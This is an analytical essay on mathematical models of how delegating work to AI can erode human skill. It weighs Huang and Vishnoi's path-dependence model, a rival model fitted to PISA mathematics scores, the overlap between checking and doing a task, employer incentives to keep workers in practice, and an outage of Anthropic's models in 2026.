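At first she benefits from the AI and still learns from the tasks she keeps. Her skill peaks at about 0.43, when she delegates about 40% of her tasks. After that, she loses skill faster than she gains it. If she had kept delegation at 30%, her skill would have risen to 0.54.

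Her results never get worse than they were on the first day. An employer who looked only at finished work would see a modest improvement. The loss appears only when she is compared with the person who never used AI, whose results overtake hers once his skill reaches about 0.44.

A small difference in how much someone delegates at the start can reverse the outcome. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who starts by delegating 20% of her tasks ends up with full skill, but if she starts at 30%, she ends up with none. Huang and Vishnoi call this path dependence. The dividing line at that skill level is about 24%. It is lower for people with less skill, so the same amount of delegation is riskier for beginners.

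### Why better AI enlarges the low-skill region

A person in this model stops increasing her delegation only when she becomes better than the AI. If the AI is more skilled, she has to reach a higher skill before that happens, and she can delegate less on the way there because a higher skill takes more practice to maintain. With Δ = 2, she can delegate up to a third of her tasks without losing skill when her skill is 0.5, but only a ninth when it is 0.8.

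In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone with a skill of 0.6 might start by delegating 20% of her tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.5, she outperforms it, delegates less over time and keeps improving. If the AI's skill is 0.8, she delegates more and more until her skill is gone. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, raising the AI's skill never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill outcome.

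As AI improves, the trap becomes easier to fall into but does less harm to the finished work. A person who delegates everything has the AI's loss, which is 0.25 when the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.9. The harm shrinks at least while the AI is available and its remaining errors are no worse than the person's would have been.

### What the model assumes

In the model, everyone who keeps practicing eventually performs perfectly, so a person working without AI always ends up doing better than one who relies on it, however good the AI is. But in a field like chess, where even the best people remain worse than the AI, full delegation would permanently give better results. Any argument that delegation is harmful in the long run would then have to be based on something other than the quality of the output.

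The decay rate, Δ, matters even more. With Δ = 2 and a skill of 0.5, delegating a task removes twice as much skill as doing a task by hand adds. Huang and Vishnoi chose Δ = 2 for illustration, not from data. If Δ were 0.1, the tipping state would move from a delegation share of 0.33 to 0.91, and most people could delegate heavily without approaching it. A low value seems more plausible for experienced workers, because the doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed no clear loss of skill.

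People also delegate to save effort, which the basic equations leave out unless the loss already includes it. If the effort saved were worth 0.11 on the scale of losses, the person in the example would keep increasing her delegation until her skill passed about 0.63, rather than 0.5, so the trap would be wider. If using AI instead added the same amount of effort, such as an extra form to fill in, she would delegate as if the AI's skill were only 0.4, and she would end up with full skill from the same start.

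The model also assumes that an outside evaluator gives accurate feedback on every task. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) warns that companies increasingly use AI to screen ideas and test them on simulated customers, so their feedback also comes from AI. A team in that position might keep delegating to an AI tool after the tool had started to do worse than the team's own staff.

Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations of their model, including AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, users who misjudge it, and people with two skills. They showed, partly by proof and partly by simulation, that the same two outcomes occur in all of them. The result therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but it isn't evidence about people. Their only worked example of fitting the model to data uses made-up numbers, as they acknowledge.

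### A rival model and school mathematics scores

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a similar pair of equations and adds social pressure, so people also delegate because others do. In its simulations, people's own capability drops sharply once AI's ability passes a threshold. People keep more than 80% of full capability when AI's ability is below 80% of an expert's, but they keep 59% when it is at 85% and 16% when it is at 90%. Judged by exam-style benchmarks, GPT-4 had already reached 86% in March 2023.

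Unlike Huang and Vishnoi, they compare their model with real data, using the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 2003 to 2022. Simpler curves fitted slightly more closely but needed 16 or 30 parameters, and the model did better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

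This fit doesn't test the loop. Park and colleagues fitted only the equation for skill and used each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation, so falling skill couldn't cause more delegation in the model. Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation, since a country where 90% of people are online hasn't delegated 90% of its mathematics. Many other things changed in schools over those two decades. The count of three parameters may also make the model look simpler than it is, because such an equation needs a starting score for each country, which adds 15 numbers if those scores came from the data.

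If the fitted learning rate is yearly, it also implies that someone who starts with no skill and never uses AI would need about 350 years to reach half of full capability. Schools take each new class well past that point within a decade. Park and colleagues' claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation depends on the same assumption, that learning nearly stops when skill is close to zero, and fits badly with the finding that people relearn old skills faster than they first acquired them.

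The main gap, as they acknowledge, is that current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its threshold or its two stable outcomes. Even the evidence for the decay rates is weak. They derived the rate for doctors from the Polish colonoscopy study by treating the whole fall in detection as lost skill. A single rate can always be made to fit a single before-and-after difference, so the fit does not test the model.

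Other models have more mixed results. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance always lowers long-run skill, but productivity falls only if the loss from deskilling outweighs what the AI adds. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* allows AI to strengthen or weaken human thinking, and describes irreversible decline as a hypothesis.

| Part of the argument | In Huang and Vishnoi's model | Evidence from people |
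|---|---|---|
| People delegate more when the tool does better | Assumed | Supported in short experiments, mixed over months |
| Unpractised skill decays | Assumed | Well established in general, uncertain for AI |
| Checking requires the same skill | Left out | Mostly indirect |
| People end up at one of two extremes | Follows from the assumptions | Not tested |

The store managers diverged in how much they delegated, but the study didn't measure their unaided skill, so it can't show whether they were heading for two different outcomes. In the university survey by Hümmer and colleagues, the share of participants confident that they could solve difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7% as AI use rose, but this is a drop in confidence, not a measured loss of skill.

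An experiment could test for path dependence directly. Researchers would let equally skilled beginners delegate different shares of their work for a few months, then lift the limits. They would test everyone without AI at regular intervals, as Di Santi and Florida propose, and divide the change in score by the time between tests to get a rate of drift. If the groups still differed long after the limits ended, early reliance would have had a lasting effect, but if they converged, there would be little sign of a trap.

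### Learning from the tool's output

People who delegate may still learn by reading what comes back. Huang and Vishnoi add this to their model with a term that pulls a person's skill towards the AI's. Under full delegation, skill then settles at

*βθ*ₐ/(*β* + Δ)

where *β* is the strength of learning from the AI. If *β* equals Δ, a person who delegates everything keeps half the AI's skill. She keeps 80% of it if *β* is four times Δ.

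If the tool is good enough and the user pays attention, skill in the "low-skill" outcome might therefore not be low. The best reason to take this seriously is that customer-support agents still did better during outages, but they had judged each reply before sending it. Someone who lets an AI agent run unattended sees much less of its work, so *β* probably shrinks as people delegate more. The same term also lowers the skill of anyone who is better than the AI, which could happen to an expert who gets used to its mediocre drafts.

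### Whether checking needs the same skill

An editor can recognise a bad chapter without being able to write a good novel. If checking a task is a separate skill from doing it, people who lose the ability to do the task could still supervise it. They might even get better at supervising, because delegating more gives them more output to review.

The most promising objection to this argument is that reviewing AI output gives people practice at judging it, but that holds only if they really review it. A manager gets a lot of practice at judging reports by closely reading 50 AI-written ones each week, but none by approving them unread. The evidence on over-reliance suggests that people drift towards approving work without reading it when a system usually works.

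How far the skills overlap also depends on the task. A person who can't write software can confirm that a booking page accepts a payment, but finding a security hole in its code takes much of the knowledge needed to write it. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial plants, where a monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like at each stage. An editor who spots a bad chapter can send it back, but some tasks require the person who notices a fault to take over, as when a pilot has to fly the aircraft.

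### Whether employers restore practice

*AI as Teammate* argues that deskilling is the easiest of the training problems to fix in principle, because people can see performance fall below its earlier level and bring back the missing practice. But they can see the decline only if somebody tests performance without the tool.

Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation gives a rough idea of how much practice would be enough. If staff must do 20% of tasks by hand and delegate the rest, skill settles at only 0.11 when the decay rate Δ is 2, but at 0.71 when Δ is 0.1. The same rule could therefore be nearly useless or quite effective, depending on a rate that nobody has measured for most jobs. Park and colleagues' simulations are closer to the pessimistic case. In them, 20% mandatory practice raises preserved capability from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is full capability, which the paper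 reports as a 92% improvement.

Employers also have to want workers to keep practicing. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Keeping a worker involved lowers output today but gives the firm a better substitute for the AI later. Suppose practice raises what a worker can produce alone by 20% of normal output. The gain averages 2% of output if the AI fails 10% of the time, but only 0.2% if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI thus weakens this reason to keep workers involved, though the model also allows workers to learn more from a system that mostly works.

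Competition for staff can change which workers a firm invests in most. Workers may prefer jobs that build their skills, and a firm with fixed pay bands can use such jobs to attract them. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm without this pressure invests most in its least skilled workers, who have the most room to improve. When workers can move easily, it may invest most in the more skilled ones, because added skill is worth more to them in the job market. This could leave the least skilled workers, who are most exposed to the trap, with the least protection from it.

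Using AI doesn't always eliminate practice, because some employers require it. Singh and colleagues cite Shell, which requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before using AI. But firms may also knowingly accept skill loss. In a model by Caosun and Aral, as Singh and colleagues describe it, a decision-maker who looks ahead can still rationally choose a level of AI use that leads to long-run skill loss.

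### Calculators and satellite navigation

Losing a skill may not matter if the tool is always available. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) considers delegation harmless when the tool is reliable and people need the skill it replaces only in limited contexts. Calculators come close to meeting both conditions. *Brainrot* (2026) cites them as a tool that does little or no harm to the abilities of adults who already know the mathematics.

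Calculators also show that supervising a tool can require only a small part of the skill it replaces. Someone who means to multiply 347 by 28 but types 280 gets 97,160. She can catch the mistake by estimating that 350 times 30 is about 10,500, without doing long multiplication. Many adults may have forgotten how to do the full calculation on paper without losing any control over the result. An AI system is harder to supervise this way because its errors don't come mainly from the user's typing, and a wrong paragraph may look as plausible as a right one.

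Park and colleagues cite a study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who used satellite navigation more had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, with a correlation of −0.68. Park and colleagues treat this correlation as roughly a 30% loss of ability, but a correlation can't show how large a loss was. The result could be the same if everyone's memory had changed by only a few per cent, with the heaviest users losing the most. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) also places satellite navigation among the tools that diminish a person's own ability.

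Most drivers can tolerate that loss, because if the signal fails they can stop, read road signs or ask someone. A ship's officer in a crowded strait may not have time to do any of this.

### Nineteen days without two models

An AI tool can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its reliability. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

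Customers had almost no warning. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon and the models were offline that evening. Anyone who assumes that an AI system will always be available is therefore predicting how governments and suppliers will behave, as well as the technology.

The episode provides very little evidence about lost skill, however. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, so most users had no time to lose skills. The order covered only two models, so people could return to the ones they had used a few days earlier. A real test would require people to lose both a tool they had used for years and its substitutes, as happened to the accountants who lost their automated system after more than a decade.

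Preparing for outages may not justify much practice by itself. Suppose a claims handler who keeps in practice can do 60% of her usual work without AI, while one who doesn't can do only 20%. If she practises by hand one day a month, she loses 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 days of work a year. If the AI is unavailable for 5 days a year, the practice saves 5 × 0.4 = 2 days, which is less than she lost. If it is unavailable for 19 days, the practice saves 7.6 days, which is more than she lost. Practice is worth more if it also helps her catch the AI's errors, because she then benefits on every day that the AI is working.
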